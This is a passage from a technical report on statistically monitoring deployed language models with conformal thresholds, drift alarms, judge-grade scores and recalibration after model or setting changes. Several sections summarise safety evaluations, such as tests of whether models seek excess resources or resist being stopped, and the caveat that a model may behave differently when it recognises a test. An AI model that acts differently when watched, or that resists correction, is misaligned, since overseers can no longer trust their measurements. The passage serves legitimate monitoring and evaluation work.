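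Small steps make the threshold slow to adjust when the method changes. At case 10,000 the step is 0.004, so if the new method needs a threshold of 0.95 instead of 0.82, the rule reaches it only after about 33 more misses than usual. The guarantee still holds if the operator increases the step again, as long as this happens rarely enough and the steps do not shrink too fast. The insurer knows when it replaces a model or judge, so it can reset the step that day without having to detect the change.

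**PID control.** *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) borrows from the proportional-integral-derivative controllers used in thermostats and similar devices. The proportional part is the direct threshold update with a constant step. It never produces infinite sets, but it depends on the scale of the scores. With a step of 0.05, a threshold of 0.82 would need 204 misses in a row to reach 10, the new judge's lowest grade. Adaptive conformal inference works with ranks, so the scale does not matter, and its threshold became infinite after only 21 misses. The paper reduces the scale problem by setting the step to a tenth of the highest recent score, so that the step grows with the new grades.

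The integral part adds a correction based on the running total of excess misses. Once this total is large enough, the correction overrides everything else, so the long-run guarantee no longer requires bounded scores. The last part is a second model that forecasts the next score, and the guarantee holds however bad its forecasts are. In a test on weekly COVID-19 deaths in California, the official forecast's 80% intervals missed 8 times in 10 weeks during the winter wave of 2020/21, while the controller's intervals missed 3 times. The controller's forecasting model could use errors already visible in other states, but earlier scores contain no similar sign of a planned judge replacement.

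**Drift detection followed by recalibration.** Liang and colleagues' method, DriftOCP, keeps the threshold fixed during each round of cases and checks whether it still covers the right share of them. The rounds grow from 3 cases to 9, 27 and so on, and the method computes each round's threshold from the previous round's scores. After every case, it checks all stretches of the current round that end with that case. If the number of covered cases in any stretch is too far from 90% of the stretch's length, relative to the square root of that length, the method starts again with a round of three cases and soon recalibrates on new scores alone.

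This guarantee instead limits the sum, over all cases, of the expected distance between the threshold's actual coverage and 90%, so periods of too much and too little coverage cannot cancel out. With N abrupt changes in T cases, the average distance is on the order of √((N+1)/T), up to logarithmic factors. No method that sets thresholds from past scores can do substantially better in the worst case. The guarantee holds only if the data are independent and the scoring functions come from separate data.

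The constants in the theorem are far too cautious for practical use. Liang and colleagues prove it for a detection limit so high that, with a target of 10%, the detector cannot react during the first 9,840 cases, even if every set misses. Until then, only the scheduled recalibration at the end of each round corrects the threshold. An operator would need a much lower detection limit, which the theorem as stated does not cover. If the date of a method change is known, the operator can start a new stage on that date.

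### Losses other than misses

Average coverage counts every miss equally, whether the model got a phone number wrong or wrongly told a customer that a claim was covered. *Conformal risk control* instead bounds the average of a loss the operator chooses, such as the share of false statements in the parts of a reply the system lets through. The loss must have a known upper limit and must never increase when the operator chooses a more cautious setting.

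For a loss between 0 and 1 and n exchangeable calibration cases, the operator picks the least cautious setting for which

(sum of calibration losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 100 cases and α = 0.10, the losses may add up to at most 9.1. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this allows nine misses, so the threshold is the 91st smallest score, as in split conformal prediction.

For an online version, the operator can replace errₜ with the loss in the update rule. The same sum then gives the limit on excess losses, as long as the most cautious setting always has zero loss. If the model makes few errors for a long time, however, the working level may keep rising, and many losses can follow before it comes back down.

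Opoku and Banahene tested whether an online rule of this kind works better when it accounts for how the prompts drift. Their method, PromptShift-CRC, gives more weight to past prompts that resemble the current one, relies on recent prompts when few are similar, and updates the working level as above. They show that the long-run bound is the same for any choice of weights, so the weights can help only by improving behaviour over shorter periods or permitting lower thresholds. Their experiments cover only ordinary misses, defined as a risk score above the threshold.

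| Method | Synthetic streams | Toxicity of GPT-2 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 80.2% | 14.4% |
| Recent scores, no online update | 31.1% | 11.4% |
| Online update, longer window | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Online update, shorter window | 8.8% | 10.0% |
| PromptShift-CRC | 9.0% | 9.5% |
| PromptShift-CRC without the online update | 21.4% | 11.2% |

*Miss rates in the 150 cases after each shift in Opoku and Banahene; the target is 10%.*

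Nearly all of the benefit comes from the online update. When Opoku and Banahene compared methods at the same average threshold, PromptShift-CRC's miss rate after a shift was within 0.55 percentage points of the plain adaptive rule's in every setting, and DtACI matched or beat PromptShift-CRC in most settings. PromptShift-CRC's main advantage is that it avoids the worst choice of window, which matters because short windows were best on the synthetic streams and long ones on the toxicity data. On the synthetic streams, even the plain adaptive rule and PromptShift-CRC missed 19 to 20% of cases in their worst stretch of 120.

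Opoku and Banahene attribute the small effect to the weak link between a prompt's topic and its risk. On MMLU, a test with questions from 57 subjects, the median risk differed widely between subject areas, but the 90th percentile, which determines the threshold, ranged only from 0.955 to 0.980. Weighting also reduces the effective number of calibration cases. Their measure of prompt drift did not work as an alarm either, since on the toxicity data the prompts least like the past had fewer misses than the others. The models were small by current standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters. They also stayed the same throughout each stream, so the results cover changes in the prompts but not a change of method.

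### Absorbing a change or reporting it

An adaptive threshold can hide the drift that an alarm is meant to detect. Suppose the insurer's model gets worse and 30% of its replies now have grades above the launch threshold. A martingale on the grades should grow, and the operator can investigate. An adaptive threshold, however, rises until only 10% of the grades exceed it, so a dashboard that shows only this percentage returns to normal even though the replies have not improved.

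Adapting the threshold to drift is useful when staff rely on the prediction sets every day. If the model becomes less certain, staff get longer lists of candidate answers that still contain the right one about 90% of the time. The decline then shows up as longer lists, so the operator should record set sizes and the working level as well as misses. Alarms based on set sizes or the working level have no guaranteed false-alarm rate.

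An operator can run the adaptive threshold and the martingale on the same stream if the martingale uses the ranks of the scores. An alarm based on the adaptive threshold's misses would be much weaker, because the update rule keeps pushing the miss rate back to 10%.

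## Choosing what to score when the stream is a language model's outputs

Neither a threshold nor a martingale can detect a change that does not affect the scores, so the choice of score matters a great deal. An operator can score a language model's outputs in many ways, which differ in the labels they require and the changes they miss. The choice also affects how close the stream is to being exchangeable while the method stays the same.

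### Changes behind an unchanged product name

Providers often update a model without changing its name. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* In one test, the models had to classify 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, as prime or not prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4 because the June version did not follow the instruction to reason step by step.

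The size of the drop in accuracy depended on the test set. The June version of GPT-4 labelled about 99% of the numbers composite, so it got nearly every composite right and nearly every prime wrong. On a test of only composite numbers, its accuracy would have been 99.8%.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. They used an API name without a date, gpt-5-chat-latest, which OpenAI can redirect to a newer version at any time, so a customer cannot tell from the name which version replied. In each conversation, another language model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas for 20 turns. Graders recorded helpful behaviours, such as pushing back, and harmful ones, such as flattery. The balance between helpful and harmful behaviour reversed from the first test to the second. The main audit had only 14 conversations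 for each combination of model and interface, so its results are rough.

The same audit found large differences between the API and the chat website. ChatGPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often on the website as through the API, even though OpenAI offers the model under that API name so that people can evaluate the website's model. An operator should therefore score the replies its customers receive.

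Choosing a dated version helps only until the provider withdraws it. The endpoints for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro changed twice during the design of the test in *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), which measures whether models try to persuade people of harmful views. In some of the most extreme categories, the newest version made such attempts about 50 percentage points less often.

### What can serve as a score

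| Score | What the operator needs | A change it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| One minus the probability of the correct option | The correct answer and the model's probabilities | Worse explanations of the same choice |
| Rank of the correct answer among repeated samples | A human check and about ten samples per question | Less agreement among samples, if the correct answer stays the most frequent |
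| Judge's grade | No label per case, but some human grades to check the judge | Faults the judge overlooks |
| Refusal indicator | A way to recognise refusals | Worse answers to the remaining questions |
| Share of unsupported claims | The source documents and a checker | Omissions, and errors in the sources |
| Position of the outcome in a probability forecast | The eventual outcome | Vaguer forecasts that are still calibrated |
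| Coherence or similarity of replies | No label | An error the model repeats consistently |

Many commercial models do not provide the probabilities of their answers. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) uses repeated sampling instead. The operator asks each question about ten times, groups equivalent answers and ranks the groups by frequency. The score is the rank of the correct answer, and a person checks the most frequent answer on 50 to 100 questions. If it is right on 95 of 100, the certified reliability is 95/101, or about 94%. But the score stays at 1 even if the share of samples with the right answer falls from nine in ten to six in ten. The share of wrong samples is a more sensitive score for early warning.

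A judge can grade free text without a label for each case. Mouzouni objects that a judge's systematic errors do not shrink as the number of samples grows. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that this matters less for detecting change, because an unchanged judge has the same biases before and after, and they cancel in the comparison. They cancel only if the replies keep the features that the judge is biased about. If the judge favours long replies and a new model version writes short ones, the grades fall even when the answers are equally good. (The judge can also change, which is a separate problem.)

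Human grades are an imperfect check on the judge. In the audit by Kirgis and colleagues, the correlation between two human graders was 0.41 for individual behaviours and 0.52 for the overall helpful and harmful scores. Each grader agreed more closely with the GPT-5 judge than with the other human.

Refusals are easier to recognise than errors. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered sensitive questions less often in June than in March. However, a refusal rate alone doesn't show whether the model should have refused those questions. A checker counts unsupported claims by comparing each statement in a reply with the insurer's policy documents. But a reply still gets a perfect score if it leaves out an important exclusion or accurately quotes an outdated policy.

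Probability forecasts suit questions with a measurable outcome. For example, the insurer's model could forecast a probability distribution for the number of days a claim will take to settle. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) scores each outcome by the probability the forecast gave to that value or a lower one. A score of 0.9 means that the forecast gave the claim a 90% chance of settling within the time it took. Farran's alarm, PITMonitor, turns these scores into conformal p-values and bets on them, using earlier p-values to choose each bet. It starts a new martingale at every case, with restart weights that add up to 1. A forecast that was biased from the start raises no alarm, because PITMonitor tests only whether the distribution of the scores changes.

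A check that the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 would miss a model that stopped distinguishing between claims. If a model with calibrated forecasts began to predict the historical distribution of settlement times for every claim, its scores would still be evenly spread.

Farran tested PITMonitor, with a false-alarm limit of 5%, on 10,000 synthetic streams. Each stream had 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after it. Farran also ran ADWIN, an established detector that compares averages over a window of adjustable length, on the same streams.

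| Change | PITMonitor's mean delay | ADWIN's mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, for all inputs | 77 | 27 |
| Gradual, for all inputs | 189 | 27 |
| Sudden, spreading from some inputs to more | 1,919 | 115 |

*Delays in cases, from Farran.*

PITMonitor raised a false alarm in 3.8% of the streams and detected the change in all the others. ADWIN raised false alarms in only 0.9% and was faster each time, but that rate was measured over stretches of 2,500 unchanged cases, and ADWIN has no guarantee for a stream that continues indefinitely. The delay of 1,919 cases matters to an insurer whose model may deteriorate first on one kind of claim. PITMonitor also raises an alarm when forecasts improve, so the operator has to inspect the scores afterwards to see whether the forecasts got better or worse.

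### Turns of a conversation

The scores may not be exchangeable even within an *epoch*, a stretch of the series scored by one unchanged method. In a conversation, each reply depends on the earlier ones, and quality can decline steadily from the first turn to the last.

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, measured this decline in 100-turn dialogues about budgets, stock levels and similar records, with an exact answer at every turn. Three models, each tested in 30 dialogues, answered about 60% of the questions correctly at the start but about 10% from turn 21 on, even in dialogues whose questions never got harder. When the models received a correct summary of the current record instead of the whole conversation, average accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher. None of the three was among the strongest models available, but for any model that declines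 this way, a martingale that treats turns as exchangeable can raise an alarm when neither the model nor the customers have changed.

Scores that need no labels gave little indication that accuracy was declining. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 0.61 in the first five turns to 0.08 in the last twenty. Over the same period, the similarity between repeated replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98, and logical coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. These scores can miss errors because a model with the wrong total can reason from it coherently and give the same wrong answer every time.

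Şenol also tested detectors on a stream of short conversations in which models solved maths problems given in parts. From the 49th conversation on, the models saw their own earlier replies, which lowered GPT-4o-mini's final success rate from 90% to 69%. Şenol set the detectors' thresholds on shuffled streams to limit false alarms to 5%. The best detector found 6.7% of these switches, hardly more than the 5% that false alarms alone could produce. Şenol designed this replay after collecting the data, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparisons.

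Short streams make detection harder still, even with correct answers available. Suppose accuracy falls from p₀ to p₁ = p₀ − δ, and the operator averages the latest W turns of m conversations. Under a normal approximation, the drop must be at least

δ ≥ (z₁₋α σ₀ + z_β σ₁) / √(mW)

for a test with false-alarm probability α to detect it with probability β. Here σᵢ = √(pᵢ(1−pᵢ)), and z_q is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability q. With an initial accuracy of 0.8, 20 turns, 5% false alarms and 80% detection, the smallest detectable drop is 0.24 for one conversation, 0.10 for six and 0.05 for eighteen. Checking at each of 67 turns raises these to 0.38, 0.15 and 0.09. The formula assumes independent turns, and positive dependence between them makes detection harder.

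The usual remedy is to give each conversation a single score, such as its worst grade or the grade of one randomly chosen turn, because conversations with different customers are much closer to exchangeable than successive turns are. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes the general form of such a score, which is computed from a completed interaction and everything that came before it. Scoring this way shrinks the sample. If the insurer reviews 1,000 replies from 100 conversations, it has 100 scores, just enough for a finite threshold at α = 0.01.

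### A changing mix of questions

Scores also shift when the model's users or their topics change. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) monitored a safety classifier, a model that flags harmful prompts, using its estimated probability that each prompt was unsafe. This score needs no labels. Each of 800 runs had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from another source, such as jailbreak attempts or reworded harmful requests. The detector compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream.

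In 86.8% of the runs, the detector raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream with no change. The mean delay was 39.7 prompts with the shorter window, and average delays ranged from about 24 to 94 prompts, depending on the classifier and the type of change. Most of the new prompts were harmful and the reference prompts were not, so these alarms show that the traffic changed, not that the classifier became less accurate. On more varied everyday traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as frequent unless Leong recalibrated the detector on representative prompts.

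Recalibrating on varied traffic widens the range of scores that count as normal, so small changes become harder to detect. Running a separate martingale for each kind of question avoids this but leaves fewer cases in each series.

A fixed set of test questions removes the customers' influence altogether. If the model stays the same and generates each answer independently, its answers to any one question are exchangeable over time. The operator can then rank each new answer's score against the scores of earlier answers to the same question. Using a fixed set requires extra queries and reveals nothing about questions outside it. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The judges in Kaplan's study rated the test questions 6 out of 7 on average for how much they resembled a test, although the questions that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others.

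### What a fixed set of questions can resolve

Kaplan's questions measure *disposition drift*, a change in a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests. Thirty questions test for self-interest (whether the model seeks more resources or influence than its task requires), and 30 test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each has six wordings. Another 35 items are harmful requests. A separate language model classifies each reply as aligned or not, and drift is the difference in the share of aligned replies between two versions of a model.

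To measure the noise, Kaplan had each of 40 model configurations answer all the questions twice, so the true difference between the two rounds was zero. On self-interest, the measured difference was typically about 3 percentage points, and the 95% intervals excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

Kaplan calculated the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time, which equals 2.8 standard errors. On self-interest, that drift was about 3 points for a model that gave the aligned answer 95% of the time, and about 6.5 to 11 points for models whose answers varied more. On the harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving any of these figures takes four times as many questions. A better classifier would help little, because classification accounts for only 2 to 16% of the variability. Extra wordings help less than new questions because answers to different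 wordings of a question are correlated, which multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three in Kaplan's data.

The test did detect drift that Kaplan had induced. Training the model Qwen3.5-9B on entirely harmful medical advice lowered its aligned share on self-interest by 12 points compared with training on correct advice. When three quarters of the advice was harmful, the test detected no drift if the model reasoned before answering, but it detected a 30-point drop when reasoning was switched off. A finding of no drift therefore applies only to the settings tested.

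These intervals are valid for one planned comparison, so an insurer that runs the test every week still needs an anytime-valid alarm. Repeating the test on an unchanged model can show in advance which changes are too small to detect.

### Late and selective labels

Suppose the insurer's reviewers need two days to find the correct answer to a billing question and three weeks for a disputed claim. The cases from this week that already have labels are then mostly billing questions, while those from last month include both kinds. The insurer can avoid this bias by waiting three weeks before it scores any case, but this delays every alarm. It can instead monitor billing questions separately and wait three weeks only for disputed claims.

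Reviewers may also look only at replies that customers complain about. The scores then change whenever customers become more or less inclined to complain. Reviewing a random sample of replies solves the problem, but reviewers then spend much of their time on unremarkable ones.

*Prediction-powered inference* reduces the need for labels by using a model to predict the missing ones and correcting for the model's errors. *Extending Prediction-Powered Inference through Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and colleagues, 2025) does this with prediction sets, and lists continuous monitoring of a deployed model's risk as one application. The insurer could estimate its share of wrong replies as follows.

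1. Use labelled replies to calibrate a conformal predictor whose set for each reply is "right", "wrong" or both.
2. Apply it to the unlabelled replies. For the lower limit, count only the replies marked "wrong". For the upper limit, add those marked with both.
3. Widen the range at each end by the predictor's miss rate, then add the usual margin for sampling error.

The widening in the third step is enough because each miss can shift the count by at most one reply. If the miss rate is 2%, and the predictor marks 5% of replies as wrong and 8% as either right or wrong, the true share of wrong replies is between 3% and 15%, apart from sampling error. More unlabelled replies would not narrow this range, so the method can confirm only a large increase in errors.

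Csillag and colleagues treat the miss rate as approximately equal to the target rate, but with only 100 labelled cases, an unlucky calibration set can put it well above the target. The rate also holds only while new cases resemble the labelled ones, which is what monitoring is meant to check. For drifting data, Csillag and colleagues point to calibration methods such as adaptive conformal inference, but these need a steady supply of new labels. Csillag and colleagues' own approach also produces *e-values*, the general form of the factors that multiply wealth in a test martingale, so predicted labels can contribute to an anytime-valid alarm.

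### Coarse and tied grades

Judge grades and refusal indicators take only a few values, so most new scores tie with old ones. Breaking these ties at random keeps the online p-value uniform, but ties are easy to mishandle. Leong had to fix two errors in the detector code, one in how it handled ties, and repeat all 800 runs, although the detection rate barely changed.

Random tie-breaking protects against false alarms, but it can't restore the information lost in a coarse score. Suppose the share of refusals rises from 5% to 15%. With a large reference set, a refusal gets a p-value between 0 and 0.05, and any other reply gets one between 0.05 and 1. The best bet for this change multiplies wealth by 3 after a refusal and by 0.89 after any other reply. Even though the refusal rate has tripled, wealth typically grows by about 7% per case and takes about 66 cases to grow a hundredfold.

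A finer scale helps only if the scores spread across it. Kaplan rescored the replies from 1 to 7, but 97% of those from the Qwen model trained on correct advice, with reasoning on, scored 7, so the new scale added little resolution. Repeating the same judgement may not help much either. When Kaplan's yes-or-no classifier labelled 600 replies a second time, 98.5% of the labels were the same. An operator can get a more varied score by using harder questions or by adding up several separate checks, such as accuracy, completeness and tone, though separate checks require more judge calls per reply.

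## How a change of method breaks the coverage guarantee

Even with a well-chosen score, the coverage guarantee holds only while the method that computes the score stays the same. If the insurer replaces its model, prompt or judge, the software keeps the launch threshold of 0.82, but the proof behind that threshold no longer applies. The miss rate may rise, fall or stay the same, and the insurer can't tell which from the old scores.

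### The step of the proof that fails

A score depends on a case z and a method m, so we can write it as s(z, m). After a method change, the calibration scores come from the old method m and the new score comes from its replacement m′:

Sᵢ = s(Zᵢ, m) for i = 1, …, n  and  Sₙ₊₁ = s(Zₙ₊₁, m′)

Suppose the cases remain exchangeable because customers ask the same kinds of question as before. With a single method, swapping two cases swaps their scores, so equally likely orderings of the cases give equally likely orderings of the scores. If the calibration cases use method m and the new case uses m′, swapping the fifth calibration case with the new case puts s(Zₙ₊₁, m) in fifth place and s(Z₅, m′) in last place. Both scores may be absent from the original list, so the new score is no longer guaranteed to be equally likely to take each of the n+1 ranks.

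The counting part of the proof still holds. The new score is at or below the threshold exactly when it lands in one of the first k positions, but this event no longer has probability k/(n+1). *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) gives the extreme case. If every old score is 0 and every new score is 1, the threshold is 0 and coverage is zero.

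The error can go in either direction, as a milder case shows. Suppose the old scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and the threshold is 0.9, so the miss rate is 0.10.

- If the new method returns √s for a case that used to score s, the new score exceeds 0.9 whenever s exceeds 0.81. The miss rate is 0.19.
- If the new method returns s², the new score exceeds 0.9 only when s exceeds √0.9, or about 0.949. The miss rate is 0.05.

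Both new methods rank the cases in the same order as the old one did. They would flag the same cases as before if the threshold were 0.949 for the first and 0.81 for the second. If the operator kept the threshold at 0.9, the miss rate would nearly double with the first method and nearly halve with the second, even though no reply had changed.

A shift in distribution can raise the error rate from α to at most α + ε, as Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) note in *ConformalGuard*, a study of phishing filters built on language models. Here ε is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any one event. In the example above, ε is 0.25 for both new methods, so the limit is 0.35. This is far above the true miss rates of 0.19 and 0.05, and it does not show whether the miss rate rises or falls. The operator would also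 need scores from the new method to estimate ε, and could use those scores to compute a new threshold directly.

### What can change, and when it matters

A change can be the event to detect or a nuisance, depending on what the operator wants to know. The table applies if the insurer wants to know whether its customers are getting worse replies.

| What changes | Example | Role in the insurer's monitoring |
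|---|---|---|
| The monitored model | The provider installs a new version | The event to detect, if replies get worse |
| The model's settings or prompt | A lower sampling temperature | The event to detect if replies get worse, a nuisance if only the reported probabilities move |
| The judge or scoring rule | A stricter grading prompt | A nuisance |
| The selection of cases | Reviewers switch from complaints to a random sample | A nuisance, though not a method change |

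Any of the changes in the table can set off an alarm for failures of exchangeability. When a new judge triggers it, the false-alarm guarantee still holds, because the scores really have stopped being exchangeable. But the insurer wanted to test whether the replies were as good as before, and the alarm provides no evidence about that. An engineer responsible for the judge would want to detect the new judge version, and would treat a change in the replies as the confounder.

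A threshold or certificate applies only to one model on one task, even if another model comes from the same family. Mouzouni certified GPT-4.1 as 94.6% reliable on grade-school maths problems and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano as 89.8% reliable. On MMLU, GPT-4.1-nano's figure was 66.5%. An operator who switched to the smaller model and kept the old certificate would overstate its reliability on the maths problems by about five percentage points.

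**The scoring rule** can change even when the model and the judge stay the same. Suppose the insurer's model again gives four candidate answers probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, so the set contains the two that reach 0.18. The insurer then adds a fifth candidate, and the model gives it 0.45. The other four probabilities shrink in proportion to total 0.55, so the second answer falls from 0.30 to 0.165 and drops out of the set.

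*Coverage Hides Churn* (2026) measures this effect in image classifiers that can learn a new label from its name alone. In five tests, the list of labels grew while the calibration stayed the same. Coverage for the old labels changed by at most 0.01, yet the decisions about old labels changed on 60 to 67% of the images. Coverage depends only on whether the prediction set contains the correct label, so it stays the same when wrong labels enter or leave the set. An operator who tracks only the miss rate can overlook a method change that affects most of the outputs.

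A method change can also alter which cases reach the calibration set. Bista and colleagues point out that in phishing detection, emails confirmed as legitimate are not a random sample. Some come from automatic clearance, and others from analysts' reviews or customers' reports. A new filter changes which emails are cleared automatically and which go to analysts, so the confirmed cases will differ too. Bista and colleagues try to limit this bias by matching the calibration set to the test cases on features that affect the score, such as whether an email includes its full technical header.

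To identify the cause of a shift afterwards, the operator needs a record of the method behind every score. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends storing the threshold and the grader's version with each reviewed sample. It also warns that a provider can make this record inaccurate by silently replacing the model under the same name. The software that reads stored scores can also introduce errors. In an anecdote from the same work, an annotation tool loaded older files with a confidence of 1.0 for every label, so all the old labels appeared maximally certain.

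### Two changes at the same moment

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, describes a problem for teams whose judge runs behind an API. When the average score falls, the product may have got worse, or the provider may have just updated the judge. A team that picks the wrong cause may withdraw a healthy version or leave a faulty one in use.

Suppose the insurer installs a new model and a new judge over the same weekend, and the average grade rises from 0.20 to 0.30, where higher means worse. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the new model behaves worse or the new judge grades more harshly.

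| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's replies | 0.20 | unknown |
| New model's replies | unknown | 0.30 |

*Average grades before and after a joint replacement.*

The whole increase comes from the judge if the new judge would have given the old replies 0.30, and from the model if it would have given them 0.20. If it would have given them 0.35, the new judge is stricter by 0.15 and the new model is better by 0.05. All three possibilities fit the observed grades equally well. Grading a million more replies would measure the 0.20 and the 0.30 more precisely but would not provide either missing number.

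The insurer can fill in one of the missing cells by having the new judge grade stored replies or by keeping the old judge running for a while. Human-labelled anchor sets are a third option. One extra cell splits the increase into a judge effect and a model effect, but the split can depend on which cell is filled. For example, if the new judge penalises long replies and the new model writes short ones, the judge effect is larger on the old model's replies than on the new model's.

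Changing the judge and the model on different dates also helps. If the judge changes in March and the model in April, the insurer can use the date of a jump in the scores to identify its likely cause. The date does not prove the cause, because customers' questions may change in the same week, for example after a storm. The insurer cannot use this method for a silent update, because it does not know when the update happened.

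### An audit of changed settings

Doula and Mühlhäuser measured how much coverage shifts when only the model's settings change. They tested eight small language models, of up to about seven billion parameters, on four multiple-choice benchmarks. The score was one minus the probability of the correct answer, and the target coverage was 90%.

The experiment varied two settings. *Quantization* stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory, and the experiment compared the 16-bit format fp16 with the 8-bit int8 and the 4-bit nf4. *Temperature* controls how strongly the model's probabilities concentrate on its most likely answers, and the values tested were 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. The model's training, the prompts and the questions were the same for all 12 combinations.

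In the main test, the deployed model always ran in nf4 at temperature 0.5. Doula and Mühlhäuser calibrated the threshold once with this setting and once with each of the other eleven.

| Benchmark | Calibrated with the deployed setting | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBPedia-14 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |
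| MobileActions | 0.901 | 0.897 | 0.882 |

*Coverage averaged over eight models, from Doula and Mühlhäuser.*

On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, prediction sets built with a threshold from the wrong setting missed the correct answer in more than a third of cases on average. The sets also became smaller, which an operator might mistake for an improvement. For Mistral-7B, the average set shrank from 7.2 answers to 4.0, while coverage fell from 0.906 to 0.650.

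The arithmetic of temperature suggests a way to predict the direction of the error, though Doula and Mühlhäuser offer no theory of it. If a model gives two candidate answers probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 at temperature 1, these become 0.84 and 0.16 at temperature 0.5, and 0.60 and 0.40 at temperature 2. Lowering the temperature from 2 to 0.5 therefore reduces the score from 0.40 to 0.16 if the preferred answer is correct, and raises it from 0.60 to 0.84 if that answer is wrong.

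With a 90% coverage target, where the threshold falls depends on how often the model's preferred answer is wrong. If it is wrong on clearly more than 10% of questions, as on MMLU-Pro, the threshold falls among the scores of wrongly answered questions. Those scores usually rise at low temperatures, so a threshold calibrated at a higher temperature is too low, and the prediction sets omit the correct answer too often. If the preferred answer is wrong on fewer than 10% of questions, the threshold falls among the scores of correctly answered questions. It is then usually too high at low temperatures, and the sets include the correct answer more often than the target requires.

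The results for Qwen2.5-7B on DBPedia-14, a task of sorting texts into 14 categories, fit this explanation. With matched calibration, the model's sets contained 0.92 answers on average and included the correct answer in 90.8% of cases. Some sets were empty, so the threshold must have fallen among the scores of questions the model got right. Calibrating with other settings raised average coverage to 94.6%.

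The same model did far worse in another test, which kept nf4 in deployment and averaged coverage over the four deployment temperatures. With mismatched calibration, its average coverage was 0.567 and its worst was 0.220. The worst coverage at temperature 0.5 was 0.881, so coverage at the other three temperatures must have been close to zero. A threshold calibrated at a low temperature was so strict that almost every set was empty at higher temperatures.

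Doula and Mühlhäuser used that test and a companion test to separate temperature from quantization.

| Deployed settings on MMLU-Pro | Matched | Mismatched, average | Mismatched, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5, averaged over the three formats | 0.906 | 0.648 | 0.520 |
| Format nf4, averaged over the four temperatures | 0.901 | 0.842 | 0.719 |

The first row is almost identical to the main result, so the large losses are not specific to nf4. Temperature also affects coverage, which improves considerably when the average includes higher deployment temperatures. Part of this improvement may come from overcoverage at some temperatures offsetting undercoverage at others.

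Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that changing either quantization or temperature alone is enough to cause errors. Their averages do not fully support this, because they fixed a factor only in deployment. Calibration covered all the other combinations of settings, so the average for one deployed temperature includes thresholds calibrated at other temperatures. Measuring the effect of quantization alone requires the temperature to be the same in calibration and deployment. Their published results give coverage for every pair of settings, which allows that comparison.

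The pattern persisted with two other nonconformity scores and with target miss rates from 5% to 30%. The averages depend on the choice of settings, however, and few operators would calibrate at temperature 2.0 and deploy at 0.5, so a typical change may do less harm than the MMLU-Pro average suggests. The audit also covers only tasks with a fixed list of answers. Doula and Mühlhäuser test more cautious thresholds, such as the largest of the twelve, for operators who do not know which setting is in use. These thresholds restore coverage in nearly all cases by enlarging the prediction sets.

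### The cost of starting afresh

The simplest response to a method change is to discard the old scores and recalibrate. For a phishing filter, Bista and colleagues have the operator freeze the new scorer, collect fresh legitimate emails, score them, compute the new ranks and only then deploy.

As at launch, the threshold is finite only if its position k is at most n. This requires (n+1)(1−α) ≤ n, which rearranges to

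n ≥ (1−α)/α.

Calibration needs at least 9 scores for α = 0.10, 19 for α = 0.05 and 99 for α = 0.01. With fewer scores, no reply can count as a miss. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) describes this problem in medical triage, where a patient counts as low-risk only if the prediction set excludes an adverse event. If there are too few past adverse events to calibrate that label's threshold, every set includes the label and the system cannot release any patients.

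When the calibration set has the minimum size, the threshold is its largest score. If the n scores are independent draws from a continuous distribution, the true miss rate exceeds x with probability (1−x)ⁿ, because all n scores must fall below the top fraction x of the distribution.

| Target miss rate | Minimum number of scores | Range of the true miss rate in 90% of calibrations | Probability that it exceeds twice the target |
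|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 0.6% to 28% | 13.4% |
| 5% | 19 | 0.3% to 15% | 13.5% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.05% to 3.0% | 13.5% |

The average miss rate equals the target in every row, so the guarantee holds, but the miss rate for a single threshold can be far from the target. For a target of 10%, the probability of a true miss rate above 20% falls from 13.4% with 9 scores to 1.9% with 50 and 0.2% with 100. The 50 to 100 human checks that Mouzouni recommends for each combination of system and task are therefore more realistic than the minimum of 9.

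The delay depends on how many cases the insurer reviews. At 50 cases a week, it collects 9 scores in a day or two and 99 in two weeks. But if disputed claims make up a fifth of the cases and have their own threshold, collecting 99 scores takes ten weeks, and reviewers need another three weeks to establish the correct answers for the last of them. If the provider updates the model every three months, a 1% threshold for disputed claims would be out of date almost as soon as it was ready.

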